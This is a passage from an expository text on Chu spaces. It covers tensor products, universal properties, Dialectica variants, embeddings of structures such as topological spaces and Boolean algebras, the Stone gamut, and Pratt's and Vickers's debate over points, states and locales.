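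The tensor product of Chu spaces also comes from algebra. Over a commutative ring, the tensor product of two modules is their tensor product as abelian groups with cm ⊗ n identified with m ⊗ cn for every scalar c. This is a coequalizer of two arrows, one for the action of c on each module. For (A, X) and (B, Y), the corresponding arrows run backward on states. Each sends a pair of functions (φ, ψ) to the same pair together with a function from A × B to K. This function is (a, b) ↦ r(a, ψ(b)) for one arrow and (a, b) ↦ s(b, φ(a)) for the other. A coequalizer in V × Vᵒᵖ is an equalizer on states, so it keeps only the pairs (φ, ψ) that make these two functions equal. These pairs are the solutions of the crossword for 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ.

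Chu(V, 1) has other monoids too. Barr shows that each consists of a monoid U in V and an object e on which U acts. In the commutative case, the objects with an action of (U, e) are the triples (A, r, X) in which U acts on A and on X, r takes values in e, and

r(ua, x) = u r(a, x) = r(a, ux).

This is again a Chu construction, but it starts from the category of objects of V with an action of U. For example, let U be the two-element group, and let its non-identity element exchange the letters 0 and 1. The matrix M, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, becomes such a triple if that element also exchanges the two rows and the two columns.

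### The universal property

Let Q be a star-autonomous category, and let F be a functor from Q to V with compatible arrows

F(q) ⊗ F(q′) → F(q ⊗ q′), I → F(I) and F(⊥) → d.

F need not preserve duals, and V may not have any. Pavlović proved, in the version published in 1997, that every such F factors through the functor p from Chu(V, d) to V that sends each object to its points. The other factor is a functor F̂ from Q to Chu(V, d) that does preserve duals, and it is unique up to isomorphism. It sends q to

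F̂(q) = (F(q), r, F(q*)),

where r is the composite F(q) ⊗ F(q*) → F(q ⊗ q*) → F(⊥) → d.

F determines the points and states of F̂(q). The points must be F(q), because p ∘ F̂ is F. The states are the points of the dual of F̂(q), which must be F̂(q*), so they are F(q*).

For example, let Q be the category of complete semilattices, let V be Set, and let F be the forgetful functor. Then F̂ sends a semilattice to a matrix over {0, 1} with a row and a column for each element. The entry at (x, m) is 0 exactly when x ≤ m. The chain 0 < 1 < 2 becomes the matrix with rows 0 0 0, 1 0 0 and 1 1 0.

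The Chu construction is right adjoint to the functor that takes a star-autonomous category and forgets that ⊥ is dualizing. Therefore, any other star-autonomous category built from V and d, with a suitable functor to V, has essentially one map to Chu(V, d) that preserves duals and agrees with the functors to V. If that category has the same universal property, it is equivalent to Chu(V, d).

The theorem also shows that the construction adds nothing when d is already dualizing, which is exactly when the embedding i of V in Chu(V, d) preserves duals. The dual of i(c) has c as its states, while i(c ⊸ d) has (c ⊸ d) ⊸ d as its states. These agree for every c only if every object is its own double dual.

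An early version of the paper drew the complaint that the setting of the theorem was ad hoc, even if the construction was not. Pavlović has to allow functors that preserve the tensor only up to arrows in one direction, and V needs pushouts as well as pullbacks. Shulman removes most of the difficulty by restating the property for maps with several inputs. A functor that preserves such maps automatically comes with the arrows F(q) ⊗ F(q′) → F(q ⊗ q′), and the theorem no longer needs pullbacks or pushouts.

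The property is stated for a fixed d, so it does not determine which alphabet to choose. It also describes only the maps into Chu(V, d), so it does not make Chu(V, d) the best star-autonomous category in which to embed V. The larger category in Shulman's work on envelopes is a better choice for an embedding that preserves the internal hom.

### Adding an operation for "before"

In 2025, *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* extended the universal property to categories with a further product. BV is a logic that adds to tensor and par a non-commutative operation, written ◁ here, for one thing happening before another. The starting point is a closed category V with a second product ◁ and suitable arrows

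(a ◁ b) ⊗ (c ◁ e) → (a ⊗ c) ◁ (b ⊗ e).

If d has an associative multiplication d ◁ d → d with a unit, Chu(V, d) inherits ◁. The points of 𝒜 ◁ ℬ are A ◁ B, its states are X ◁ Y, and its pairing multiplies the values of r and s. For sets, we can take ◁ to be the Cartesian product and multiply the letters 0 and 1 as numbers. M ◁ M is then the 4 × 4 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, whereas M ⊗ M is 4 × 2. A product that acts separately on points and states generally cannot serve as the tensor because it has no internal hom, but ◁ is not required to have one. ◁ also commutes with duals, since transposing 𝒜 ◁ ℬ gives 𝒜* ◁ ℬ*.

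The proof uses a two-categorical version of Pavlović's theorem, in which the Chu construction acts on functors and natural transformations as well as on categories. The product ◁ is a functor from V × V to V, and its associativity is a natural isomorphism. The construction therefore carries over both the operation and its laws, and it remains right adjoint to forgetting the duality.

The intended application is physics. An intervention is something an agent can do to a device in a laboratory, and a context is a surrounding process with a hole for the laboratory. In an earlier model, the dual of a simple context was an intervention, but taking the dual again did not always return the original context. In the new model, each object is a pair of an intervention and a context, with a rule for inserting one into the other, so swapping them gives an exact dual. The tensor describes agents who cannot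 communicate, ◁ describes agents who can communicate in one direction, and par describes agents who can communicate in any way. The model works for any theory of processes that forms a symmetric monoidal category, including infinite-dimensional quantum theory, which an earlier construction of BV-categories could not handle.

### Removing duplicates

In *Separability of tensor in Chu categories of vector spaces*, Barr (1999) calls an object (A, r, X) separated if the arrow A → X ⊸ d is monic, which for sets means injective, and extensional if the arrow X → A ⊸ d is monic. For Chu spaces over a set, separated means no repeated rows and extensional means no repeated columns. Barr writes chu(V, d), with a small c, for the subcategory of objects with both properties.

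This subcategory is not closed under the tensor product, since M ⊗ M has repeated rows. The remedy is to merge equal rows after taking a tensor product and equal columns after taking an internal hom. Let S and E be these two operations. For biextensional 𝒜, ℬ and 𝒞,

Hom(S(𝒜 ⊗ ℬ), 𝒞) ≅ Hom(𝒜 ⊗ ℬ, 𝒞) ≅ Hom(𝒜, ℬ ⊸ 𝒞) ≅ Hom(𝒜, E(ℬ ⊸ 𝒞)).

The first step holds because a morphism into a matrix without repeated rows must send equal rows to the same point. The last step is the corresponding statement for columns. For a general V, Barr showed in 1998 that chu(V, d) is star-autonomous if V has a suitable way to factor arrows, similar to factoring a function into a surjection and an injection.

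Vector spaces need no correction. For a state x of 𝒜 and a state y of ℬ, the formulas φ(a) = r(a, x)y and ψ(b) = s(b, y)x define a state of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ whose value at a ⊗ b is r(a, x)s(b, y), and these states are enough to distinguish any two elements of A ⊗ B. For M, the same formula would give a grid with one 1 and three 0s, which is not a state because it has a row 00 and the word 00 is not in M's dictionary.

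In chu(V, d), each half of a morphism determines the other, so we can treat a morphism as a single function with a continuity condition, as in topology. *Topological ∗-autonomous categories, revisited* (Barr, 2016) extends the earlier theorem on real and complex vector spaces to spherically complete fields, in which a family of closed balls has a common point whenever every finite subfamily does. The p-adic numbers, which André Joyal had asked about, are an example. Let k be such a field and V the category of vector spaces over k. Then chu(V, k) is equivalent to the category of topological vector spaces over k with the weakest topology for their continuous functionals, and also to the category of those with the strongest. Both equivalences hold whether k has its own topology or the discrete one.

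The price is that the subcategory cannot represent an object with two points that behave alike, which working up to biextensional equivalence still allows.

### When the order of a product matters

When modules over a ring have separate left and right actions, A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A can differ. For example, let A be the integers, with a variable x that multiplies by 1 on the left and by 2 on the right, and let B be the integers with the two actions swapped. As groups, A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A are both the integers, but x multiplies by 1 on both sides of A ⊗ B and by 2 on both sides of B ⊗ A.

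In such a category there are two internal homs, and hence two ways to map an object into d. A pair (A, X) then no longer suffices, because the dual of the dual may be a new object. In Barr's 1995 version, an object is a sequence that is infinite in both directions,

…, V₋₁, V₀, V₁, V₂, …,

with a pairing Vᵢ ⊗ Vᵢ₊₁ → d for every i. A morphism runs forward at even places and backward at odd places. To take the dual, we shift the sequence by one place, so taking it twice shifts the sequence by two.

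Barr calls d cyclic when the two homs into d are naturally isomorphic, and the sequences then reduce to pairs. For instance, the subsets of a group form a biclosed category in which the tensor of two subsets is the set of all products of their elements. A subset d is cyclic exactly when conjugation leaves it unchanged, because vu then lies in d whenever uv does. Among the relations on a set under composition, only inequality and the relation that relates every pair are cyclic.

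Barr wanted this version partly because a logic with a commutative tensor cannot express dependence on time. This version is harder to work with, although it helps to describe it using modules with actions on both sides instead of one. It also loses a standard way to model the operation ! of linear logic, because that method relies on commutative copying, which makes no sense without a commutative tensor.

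### Inequalities in place of equations

Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica categories, named after an interpretation of logic by Kurt Gödel, have the same objects as the Chu construction. *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* compares the two and, as its abstract puts it, finds them "rather different in other ways". In the version closest to Chu spaces, which *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* (2006) covers, K has an order, and a morphism must satisfy

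r(a, h(y)) ≤ s(g(a), y).

Over {0, 1} with 0 ≤ 1, there are two such morphisms from M to the one-entry matrix (1), one for each column of M. Chu(Set, {0, 1}) has none.

K also needs a commutative operation • with a matching implication, such as "and" on {0, 1}. The states of the tensor product are then all pairs of functions φ: A → Y and ψ: B → X, with no equation relating them, and the entry at (a, b) is r(a, ψ(b)) • s(b, φ(a)). M ⊗ M then has sixteen states instead of two. The construction needs products but no pullbacks. But transposing a matrix reverses the inequality, so the dual must also reverse the order on the letters, for example by exchanging 0 and 1. If K has no negation that is its own inverse, the category is closed, but this construction does not make it star-autonomous.

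The Dialectica formulas also show that a category and its duality do not determine the tensor. Let K be {0, 1} with no order between different letters, so that ≤ means equality, and let • be addition modulo 2. The morphisms are now exactly those of Chu(Set, {0, 1}), and the dual is again the transpose. But a morphism from the new tensor product of 𝒜 and ℬ to 𝒞 consists of functions f, p and q with

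r(a, q(b, z)) + s(b, p(a, z)) = t(f(a, b), z),

whereas the Chu tensor requires all three terms to be equal. Moving the second term to the right shows that the new tensor has an internal hom, and the one-entry matrix (0) is both its unit and its dualizing object. So Chu(Set, {0, 1}) has two star-autonomous structures with the same dual.

Pavlović had pointed out that the tensor might not be unique and found a condition that determines it uniquely. The product of i(c) and ℬ must have c ⊗ B as its points and c ⊸ Y as its states, with the evident pairing. The tensor based on addition violates this condition even when c has one element. In that case, if ℬ has two points and two states, its product with i(c) has eight states instead of two.

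Shulman obtains both the Chu and Dialectica constructions from a more general one by treating an equation between several terms as a special kind of inequality. The tensor product exists as a pullback in the Chu construction and through the operation on K in the Dialectica construction. Both sets of conditions hold at once only when K has a single element, and the result is then V × Vᵒᵖ again.

### Isomorphisms in place of equations

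Shulman also replaces sets by categories and the alphabet by the category Set. An object of this 2-Chu construction consists of two categories and a functor that assigns a set to each pair of a point and a state. Any category C gives an example, with Cᵒᵖ as points, C as states, and Hom(a, x) as the entry at a and x. Requiring two sets to be equal would be too strict, so a morphism includes a natural isomorphism between the two sides of the adjointness condition. For the objects that come from two categories C and D, it reads

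Hom(a, h(y)) ≅ Hom(g(a), y).

This is the definition of an adjunction, with h right adjoint to g. Similarly, the relation between the tensor and internal hom of a closed category becomes a map with two inputs. The 2-Chu construction also contains dualities between kinds of categories, much as Chu(Set, {0, 1}) contains the duality between Boolean algebras and Stone spaces.

The extra generality makes the construction more complicated. Three equations are enough to make four elements equal, but four isomorphic sets have six pairwise isomorphisms, which must all be compatible. The tensor product is associative only up to equivalence. Maps with no inputs and no outputs also cause a difficulty. Such a map should be a set, but composing an object a, an adjunction and an object y in the two possible orders gives Hom(a, h(y)) and Hom(g(a), y), which are isomorphic but not equal. Shulman avoids the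 problem by allowing exactly one map of this kind, and knows of no real use for others.

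## How much of mathematics can Chu spaces represent?

Sets embed in Chu(Set, K) as the matrices that contain every possible column once. If we leave out some columns, the rest determine which functions between points belong to morphisms, so they can encode structure. Pratt claims that Chu spaces can "mimic" any relational structure and the objects of any small category, which is a category whose arrows form a set. De Paiva and Pratt report that Lafont and Streicher embedded topological spaces and vector spaces in 1991, and that Pratt added relational structures in 1993 and small categories in 1996.

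### Maps into a two-element object

Many familiar examples follow a recipe that nLab describes. Let C be a category whose objects are sets with some structure and whose arrows are the functions that preserve it. Let 2 be an object of C whose underlying set is {0, 1}. The recipe sends an object c to the Chu space whose points are the elements of c and whose states are the arrows from c to 2. The entry at a point a and a state x is x(a).

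An arrow f: c → d gives a morphism whose backward function sends each state y to y ∘ f. A function f from c to d is the forward function of a morphism exactly when y ∘ f is an arrow for every arrow y from d to 2. The embedding is full if every such f is an arrow, which depends on whether d has enough arrows into 2 to determine its structure.

For topological spaces, let 2 be the Sierpiński space, whose open sets are ∅, {1} and {0, 1}. A continuous function x from a space to 2 corresponds to the open set of points where x is 1, so the states of a space are its open sets. The adjointness condition is continuity, as in the earlier comparison with topology, so the embedding is full. Petrakis (2021) observes in *Chu representations of categories related to constructive mathematics* that this argument uses none of the axioms of topology, so it also works for sets with an arbitrary family of chosen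 subsets.

Petrakis also takes the real numbers as the alphabet and the continuous real-valued functions on a space as its states. This embedding is full for completely regular spaces. In such a space, for any open set U and any point q in U, some continuous function φ is 1 at q and 0 outside U. If a function f into the space has f(p) = q and φ ∘ f is continuous, then f sends all points near p into U. Other spaces can have too few continuous real-valued functions. On the Sierpiński space, for example, only the constant functions are continuous, so every function into that space would be a morphism.

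For partially ordered sets, let 2 have the order 0 < 1. The elements that an order-preserving function to 2 sends to 1 form an up-set, a subset that contains everything above each of its members. Suppose f: P → Q is a function for which the inverse image of every up-set is an up-set, and let p ≤ p′ in P. The set of all q in Q with f(p) ≤ q is an up-set. Its inverse image contains p, so it also contains p′. Therefore f(p) ≤ f(p′), so f preserves order.

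The up-sets of a poset form a topology, so posets embed in topological spaces and then in Chu spaces. Pratt's web page *Chu Spaces* gives an example of what topology adds to order, using the natural numbers with ∞ above them all. If we delete the column for the up-set {∞}, the other columns still form a topology and determine the same order. But every open set that contains ∞ now contains all the numbers from some point on, so ∞ has become a limit of the sequence 0, 1, 2, ….

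Complete semilattices have one state for each element m, and the entry at x and m is 0 exactly when x ≤ m. The adjointness condition for f and h therefore reads

x ≤ h(m) exactly when f(x) ≤ m.

An element m is above f(x) for every x in a set S exactly when h(m) is above the supremum of S, or equivalently when m is above f(sup S). So f(sup S) is the supremum of the values f(x), which means f preserves suprema.

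For vector spaces over the two-element field, the states are the linear functionals. Suppose that φ ∘ f is linear for every functional φ on the target. Then

φ(f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v)) = 0

for every φ. To conclude that f is linear, we need a functional that is nonzero at any given nonzero vector. A basis provides one, since each coordinate is a functional. For infinite-dimensional spaces, the existence of a basis generally depends on the axiom of choice. The same argument works over any field k if the alphabet is the set of elements of k.

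The recipe fails for groups. ℤ/3 has only the trivial homomorphism to the two-element group, so its matrix would be a single column with three equal entries. All 27 functions from ℤ/3 to itself would then be morphisms, but only three are homomorphisms.

### Relations and the size of the alphabet

We can describe the multiplication of a group by the set of triples (x, y, z) with xy = z. A function between groups is a homomorphism exactly when it sends every such triple in the first group to such a triple in the second. More generally, an n-ary relational structure is a set X with a set R of n-tuples of its elements, and a homomorphism from (X, R) to (Y, S) is a function that sends every tuple in R to a tuple in S. By Pratt's theorem, these structures embed fully in Chu(Set, K) for an alphabet K of 2ⁿ letters, with the elements of X as points.

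The letters are the subsets of {1, …, n}, so a column corresponds to n subsets a₁, …, aₙ of X. Its entry at x is the set of i for which x is in aᵢ. The column is a state of (X, R) if every tuple (x₁, …, xₙ) in R has xᵢ in aᵢ for at least one i.

Let f be a homomorphism from (X, R) to (Y, S), and let (b₁, …, bₙ) be a state of (Y, S). If (x₁, …, xₙ) is in R, then (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) is in S, so f(xᵢ) is in bᵢ for some i, which means xᵢ is in f⁻¹(bᵢ). Hence (f⁻¹(b₁), …, f⁻¹(bₙ)) is a state of (X, R), and f together with this inverse-image map on states is a morphism of Chu spaces.

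For the converse, suppose f is not a homomorphism. Then some tuple (x₁, …, xₙ) is in R, but (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) is not in S. Let bᵢ contain every element of Y except f(xᵢ). Any tuple in S differs from (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) in some place i, where its entry is in bᵢ, so (b₁, …, bₙ) is a state of (Y, S). But no xᵢ is in the inverse image of bᵢ, so this state does not pull back to a state of (X, R), and f is not part of a morphism.

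For groups, n is 3 and the alphabet has eight letters. The two-element group, {0, 1} under addition, has 41 of the 64 possible columns as its states. One of these states has a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = {0}, because each of the triples (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) contains a 0. The constant function with value 1 pulls this state back to three empty sets, which do not form a state. So the constant function, which is not a homomorphism, is not a morphism of Chu spaces either.

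To handle several relations at once, *Chu Spaces* joins a tuple from each relation into one long tuple. This fails when one relation is empty, because there are then no long tuples and every function becomes a homomorphism. We can avoid the problem by combining states instead of tuples. A combined state consists of one state for each relation, and each of its letters records the corresponding letters of those states. A function pulls combined states back to combined states exactly when it preserves every relation. The alphabet still has 2ᵏ letters, where k is the total number of places in the relations.

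The same device combines algebra with topology. If each state of a topological group pairs a group state with an open set, the morphisms are the continuous homomorphisms. This takes 8 × 2 = 16 letters, and *Chu Spaces* gives the same number. Sixteen letters are also enough for rings, because a single four-place relation, consisting of the tuples (x, y, x + y, xy), records both operations.

### Any small category

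Let C be a small category, and let K be the set of all its arrows. We send an object c to the Chu space whose points are the arrows into c and whose states are the arrows out of c. The entry at a: b → c and x: c → e is the composite x ∘ a. An arrow f: c → d sends each point a of c to f ∘ a and each state y of d back to y ∘ f. The adjointness condition, y ∘ (f ∘ a) = (y ∘ f) ∘ a, holds because composition is associative.

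We must show that there are no other morphisms. Let (g, h) be a morphism from the space of c to the space of d, so that

h(y) ∘ a = y ∘ g(a)

for every arrow a into c and every arrow y out of d. If a is the identity on c and y is the identity on d, the equation becomes h(id_d) = g(id_c). Call this arrow f. It starts at c because it is a state of c, and it ends at d because it is a point of d. Setting only y to the identity gives g(a) = f ∘ a, and setting only a to the identity gives h(y) = y ∘ f. So (g, h) comes from f. No other arrow gives the same morphism, because f is g(id_c). Different objects also have different spaces, since id_c is a point only of c.

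For example, let C have one object and two arrows, the identity e and an arrow s with s ∘ s = e. The matrix of the object is the multiplication table with rows e s and s e. If we write 1 for e and 0 for s, the table becomes the matrix M. By the theorem, M has exactly two morphisms to itself, which agrees with the direct count.

This theorem depends heavily on its choice of alphabet, because the alphabet already contains every arrow of C and the matrices are pieces of C's composition table. A construction designed for a particular category can need far fewer letters. Petrakis studies complemented subsets, which Errett Bishop introduced to avoid negation in constructive mathematics. In ordinary terms, a complemented subset of X is a pair of disjoint subsets, A¹ and A⁰. There is an arrow from (A¹, A⁰) to (B¹, B⁰) when A¹ is contained in B¹ and B⁰ is contained in A⁰.

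Petrakis embeds this category in Chu(Set, X × X). The points are A¹, the states are A⁰, and the entry at a and x is the pair (a, x). The adjointness condition (a, h(y)) = (g(a), y) implies that g(a) = a and h(y) = y. If none of the four sets is empty, a morphism therefore exists exactly when the two inclusions hold. When X has three elements, the alphabet has nine letters, while the category has 216 arrows.

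The points in the general theorem are arrows. Pratt also states a version for small concrete categories, whose objects have underlying sets. In this version, the points of c are its elements, the states are still the arrows out of c, and the entry at a and x is x(a). The alphabet is the disjoint union of all the underlying sets. Setting y = id_d in the adjointness condition gives g(a) = h(id_d)(a), so g is the function of h(id_d), an arrow out of c. Since the values of g lie in d, this arrow ends at d. This last step requires c to have an element, and the theorem can fail for empty objects, because any two matrices without rows have a morphism in at least one direction, even if C has no arrow between the objects.

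*Structure from sorts, properties, and composition* (Pratt, 2011) describes a more general construction in which points are maps from certain chosen objects and states are maps to others. For directed graphs, the points can be the vertices and edges, and the states can be the maps to the graph whose vertices are the integers, with an edge from each i to i + 1. A state labels the vertices with integers that increase by one along every edge. If two paths of different lengths join the same two vertices, no such labelling exists and the graph has no states. As with groups, the choice of target determines which structures we can detect from the states.

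### Stone duality as transposition

A Boolean algebra is a set with operations "and", "or" and "not" that obey the laws of classical logic. For example, the subsets of a fixed set form a Boolean algebra. Under the two-element recipe, the states of a Boolean algebra B are the homomorphisms from B to {0, 1}, each of which assigns every element a truth value in a way that respects the operations. Marshall Stone showed that these assignments form a topological space, now called the Stone space of B. For each element b, the assignments x with x(b) = 1 form a clopen set (one that is both open and closed), and every clopen set arises in this way from exactly one b.

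To apply the recipe to Stone spaces, we let 2 be {0, 1} with every subset open. The states of a Stone space are then its clopen sets. So the matrix of B, which has elements as rows and assignments as columns, is the transpose of the matrix of its Stone space. Transposition also turns a homomorphism between Boolean algebras into a continuous function in the opposite direction.

The Boolean algebra with elements 0, p, ¬p and 1 has two assignments:

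| Element | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p | 1 | 0 |
| ¬p | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The transpose has two points and all four possible columns, so it represents a two-point space in which every subset is open. For an infinite example, let B consist of the sets of natural numbers that are finite or have a finite complement. Each number n has an assignment that gives a set the value 1 when the set contains n. The only other assignment gives 1 to the sets with finite complement. The Stone space is the natural numbers with a limit point ∞.

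Both embeddings are full. A function between Stone spaces is continuous if the inverse images of clopen sets are clopen, because every open set is a union of clopen sets. For Boolean algebras, fullness depends on having enough assignments to distinguish any two elements. Proving that enough assignments exist in general requires the ultrafilter theorem, a weak form of the axiom of choice.

Transposition gives a dual for every category that embeds in Chu spaces, but it does not identify the structures that the transposed matrices represent. For Boolean algebras, Stone's theorem identifies them. For sets, they are complete atomic Boolean algebras, which are the algebras of all subsets of a set. Other dualities require a different alphabet or base category. As nLab notes, the duality between compact and discrete abelian groups embeds in a Chu construction on topological abelian groups, with the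 circle as the alphabet.

### The Stone gamut

*The Stone Gamut* (Pratt, 1995) arranges mathematical objects along two axes according to their matrices. The horizontal axis, coherence, runs from −1 for sets to 1 for complete atomic Boolean algebras. The vertical axis is the size of the alphabet.

nLab's *Stone gamut* gives a formula for finite matrices over {0, 1}. Suppose that a matrix has r rows and c columns after we merge duplicates. It lacks P = 2ʳ − c of the possible columns and Q = 2ᶜ − r of the possible rows. Its horizontal position is

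(P − Q) / (P + Q).

A set has every possible column, so P is 0 and the position is −1. Transposing a matrix reverses the sign. Here are some small examples, with the number of functions on the points that are morphisms:

| Structure | Matrix | Coherence | Morphisms to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 3 elements | 3 × 8 | −1 | 27 of 27 functions |
| Chain of 3 elements | 3 × 4 | −9/17 | 10 of 27 |
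| Chain of 3, maps preserve the least element | 3 × 3 | 0 | 6 of 27 |
| Two-dimensional vector space over the two-element field | 4 × 4 | 0 | 16 of 256 |
| Chain of 4, maps preserve both ends | 4 × 3 | 9/17 | 10 of 256 |
| Boolean algebra of 8 elements | 8 × 3 | 1 | 27 of 16,777,216 |

*Chu Spaces* describes this axis as stiffness and compares sets to sand, vector spaces to a block of rubber, and Boolean algebras to the stiffest objects. The last column of the table makes this comparison precise. Every function between sets is a morphism, but very few functions between Boolean algebras are. The two chains with coherence −9/17 and 9/17 are duals, so they have the same number of morphisms.

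Pratt noticed that the formula gives no matrix a position between −1/3 and 1/3 other than 0. Square matrices are at 0, but adding a single column doubles the number of possible rows, so Q becomes about twice P. Chains therefore approach −1/3 as they grow but never reach it. nLab's list of examples, which gives sets the value 1 and places total orders between 0 and 1/3, does not fit its formula. Since the formula uses only the size of a matrix, it gives a vector space the same value as any other structure with a square matrix.

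The vertical axis starts with an alphabet of no letters. A matrix over this alphabet cannot have both rows and columns. A matrix with only rows represents a set, since every function on points is a morphism, and one with only columns represents a complete atomic Boolean algebra. With one letter, all entries are equal, so each matrix is a set and a Boolean algebra that do not interact. The usual examples of Stone duality appear at two letters, and groups, rings, fields, graphs and categories all appear by sixteen.

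In *Golden Age/FOM plans* (1997), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Pratt adds that relational structures fill their levels "exceedingly sparsely". For example, a set of two elements has 16 binary relations. Over the corresponding alphabet of four letters, two points have 16 possible columns, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of columns. Only 16 of these sets represent a binary relation.

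### What a full embedding preserves

A full embedding preserves composition and identities, so two objects are isomorphic exactly when their Chu spaces are, and each object has the same symmetries as its Chu space. *Big Toy Models* (2009), which uses Chu spaces to represent physical systems, calls any full and faithful functor a representation and reserves "strict representation" for a full embedding. Neither kind of functor has to preserve products, sums or tensor products.

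The two-element recipe preserves a colimit exactly when the colimit's underlying set is the colimit of the underlying sets. The states always match, because arrows from a colimit to 2 are compatible families of arrows from its parts, and these are also the states of the colimit in Chu spaces. The condition always holds for topological spaces but fails for vector spaces, even for sums. As a vector space, the sum of two copies of the two-element field has four elements, each with a different row. The sum of their matrices also has four points, but it keeps the two zero vectors separate, and both have a row of 0s.

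Chu spaces do not preserve products of topological spaces, because the Chu product can lack some of the open sets. Let S be the Sierpiński space. The product of two copies of its matrix has six columns, three from each copy, but only four are distinct: the empty set, the whole product, {1} × S and S × {1}. The topological product S × S also has the intersection and the union of {1} × S and S × {1} as open sets. The Chu product omits these because it never combines states from the two factors.

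The tensor product of two spaces differs from their product as well. By the crossword rule, its states are the sets whose horizontal and vertical slices are all open. For two copies of the real line, one such set is the plane without the points (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3) and so on. Each horizontal or vertical line contains at most one of the removed points, so every slice is open. But the set is not open in the plane, because it contains (0, 0) but no disc around it.

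For vector spaces over the two-element field, the tensor product in Chu(Set, {0, 1}) has pairs of vectors as points and bilinear functions as states. If both spaces have dimension 2, there are 16 pairs. Seven of them contain a zero vector and share the same row of 0s, so there are only ten different rows. The usual tensor product has 16 elements, all with different rows. To obtain it directly, we have to apply the Chu construction to vector spaces instead of sets.

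*Chu Spaces* also claims that the common representation removes the walls between the categories of mathematics. Chu(Set, {0, 1}) does have morphisms between different kinds of objects, but not in every case. Under these embeddings, no vector space over the two-element field has a morphism to a topological space. The whole topological space is an open set, so it would have to pull back to a column of 1s, but the columns of the vector space are linear functionals, which are all 0 at the zero vector. In the other direction, the morphisms from a topological space to the one-dimensional vector space correspond to the topological space's open sets.

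### Spaces with too few points

In January 2023, the computer scientist Steve Vickers raised a different objection in an exchange with Pratt about locales on the categories mailing list. A locale describes a space by its lattice of open sets, without assuming that the space has points. A point of a locale is a function from this lattice to {0, 1} that preserves finite intersections and arbitrary unions. In *Terminology for point-free topology?*, Vickers (2023) argued that a Chu space pairs two sets, and that requiring a set of points "smashes too much topological structure to work well in general".

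Some locales have no points at all. One example is the lattice of open subsets of the real line that equal the interior of their closure, where the join of a family of sets is the interior of the closure of their union. Suppose this locale has a point x, and let u be the join of all the sets that x sends to 0. Then x also sends u to 0, so u is not the whole line, and there are two disjoint nonempty sets of the lattice outside u. Since neither is contained in u, x sends both to 1 and must also send their intersection to 1. But their intersection is empty, and x sends the empty set to 0. The Chu space of this locale would have no rows, so all its columns would be equal.

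Vickers was also concerned with less exotic cases. We can treat a continuous function from E to B as a family of spaces, with one space over each point of B. To reason about the family as if it were a single space, mathematicians work in the category of sheaves on B, whose objects behave like sets that vary over B. In this category, the family's points are sections, which are continuous functions that assign to each point of an open subset of B a point of E over it.

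Vickers referred to an example over the Sierpiński space in which there are too few of these points. For a simple case of the problem, let E be a single point that lies over 0. Every nonempty open subset of the Sierpiński space contains 1, and nothing in E lies over 1, so E has no sections over any of these subsets. The set of points is therefore empty, although E is not. Pratt had asked whether replacing Set by a category of this kind would help. Vickers thought it would make the problem worse, because points are harder to find without the axiom of choice.

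Pratt (2023), in a reply under the same subject line, suggested that a suitably defined dense set of points might be enough. In flat n-dimensional space, this could be the points whose coordinates are fractions with a power of 2 as denominator. For Euclidean geometry, it could be the numbers constructible with ruler and compass. If "dense" has its usual meaning, a dense set does not always represent the full topology. The real line and the real line without π are different open sets, but they contain the same constructible numbers, so they would have the same column. To distinguish all the open sets of the line, we need every real number as a point.

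Vickers instead proposed using generalized points, which can lie outside Set, especially the generic point of a locale. The generic point resembles a formal parameter in a computer program, which has only the properties that follow from its type and can be replaced by any actual value. Pratt took the generic point to be a kind of dense point, but Vickers rejected this interpretation. Pratt also conceded that if point-free topology replaces concrete points by generic ones, "I no longer see how to represent a locale as a Chu space".

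Pratt's theorem on small categories does represent any small category of locales by Chu spaces. The points of each Chu space are the arrows into the corresponding locale, which are its generalized points, and the identity arrow corresponds to the generic point. But the alphabet then consists of arrows between locales instead of 0 and 1, and the proof relies mainly on the generic point, recovering every morphism from that point's image. Vickers had remarked that if one adapted Chu spaces to admit the generic point, one might as well use it on its own.

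## What did Pratt mean by a duality of points and states?

Pratt's interpretation gives rows and columns equal standing, whereas the embeddings of Boolean algebras, groups and spaces start from the elements of a structure and use the columns to record how those elements behave. On the web page *Chu Spaces*, he calls the points subjects and the states predicates, and r(a, x) is the value of the predicate x for the subject a. He prefers to take both as given and let the matrix relate them, rather than define predicates as functions on subjects or subjects as functions on predicates. He therefore says "subject" instead of "individual", because an individual could exist on its own, while a subject and a predicate are the two halves of an elementary proposition. The two differ only in how they transform, since morphisms map subjects forward and predicates backward.

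Pratt claims that mathematicians have favoured individuals. The usual definition of a topological space starts with points and then selects certain sets of them as open, and the usual definition of a vector space starts with vectors and treats linear functionals as functions on them. He links this habit to philosophy, where he says David Hume made the physical side basic and George Berkeley the mental side, and he suggests that mathematicians sided with Hume. He offers no historical evidence for the link, and Hume is an odd choice, since Pratt gave the same role in an earlier paper to Thomas Hobbes, who regarded mind as a product of matter. The claim about mathematics is easier to support, although locales are an exception because their definition starts with open sets. Pratt thinks the habit hides a symmetry. He compares duality to negation, which the natural numbers lack until we add the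 negative integers.

Starting with predicates also changes how we record structure. A relation lists the elements that go together, such as the triple (2, 3, 5) for 2 + 3 = 5, whereas a Chu space lists the ways elements can "dissociate", as Pratt put it in 1998. For example, the order 0 < 1 has three up-sets, so its matrix has three of the four possible columns on two points and lacks the column with 1 at the lower point and 0 at the upper one. In *The Duality of Time and Information in Concurrency and Branching Time*, Pratt (2018) defines a property of a Chu space as a set of columns that the space lacks. A set lacks no columns, so it has only the trivial property. Morphisms respect these properties, because no column of the target can pull back to a column that the source lacks.

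### Descartes's problem

Pratt applied this idea to the mind in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics*, a paper for a computer science conference in 1995. René Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact in the pineal gland. Critics objected that such different substances could not affect each other. Nicolas Malebranche replied that God arranges each apparent interaction, and Gottfried Leibniz argued that mind and body stay perfectly synchronized without interacting. Many other philosophers accepted only one substance. Berkeley denied that matter exists, and Hobbes denied that the mind is separate from matter.

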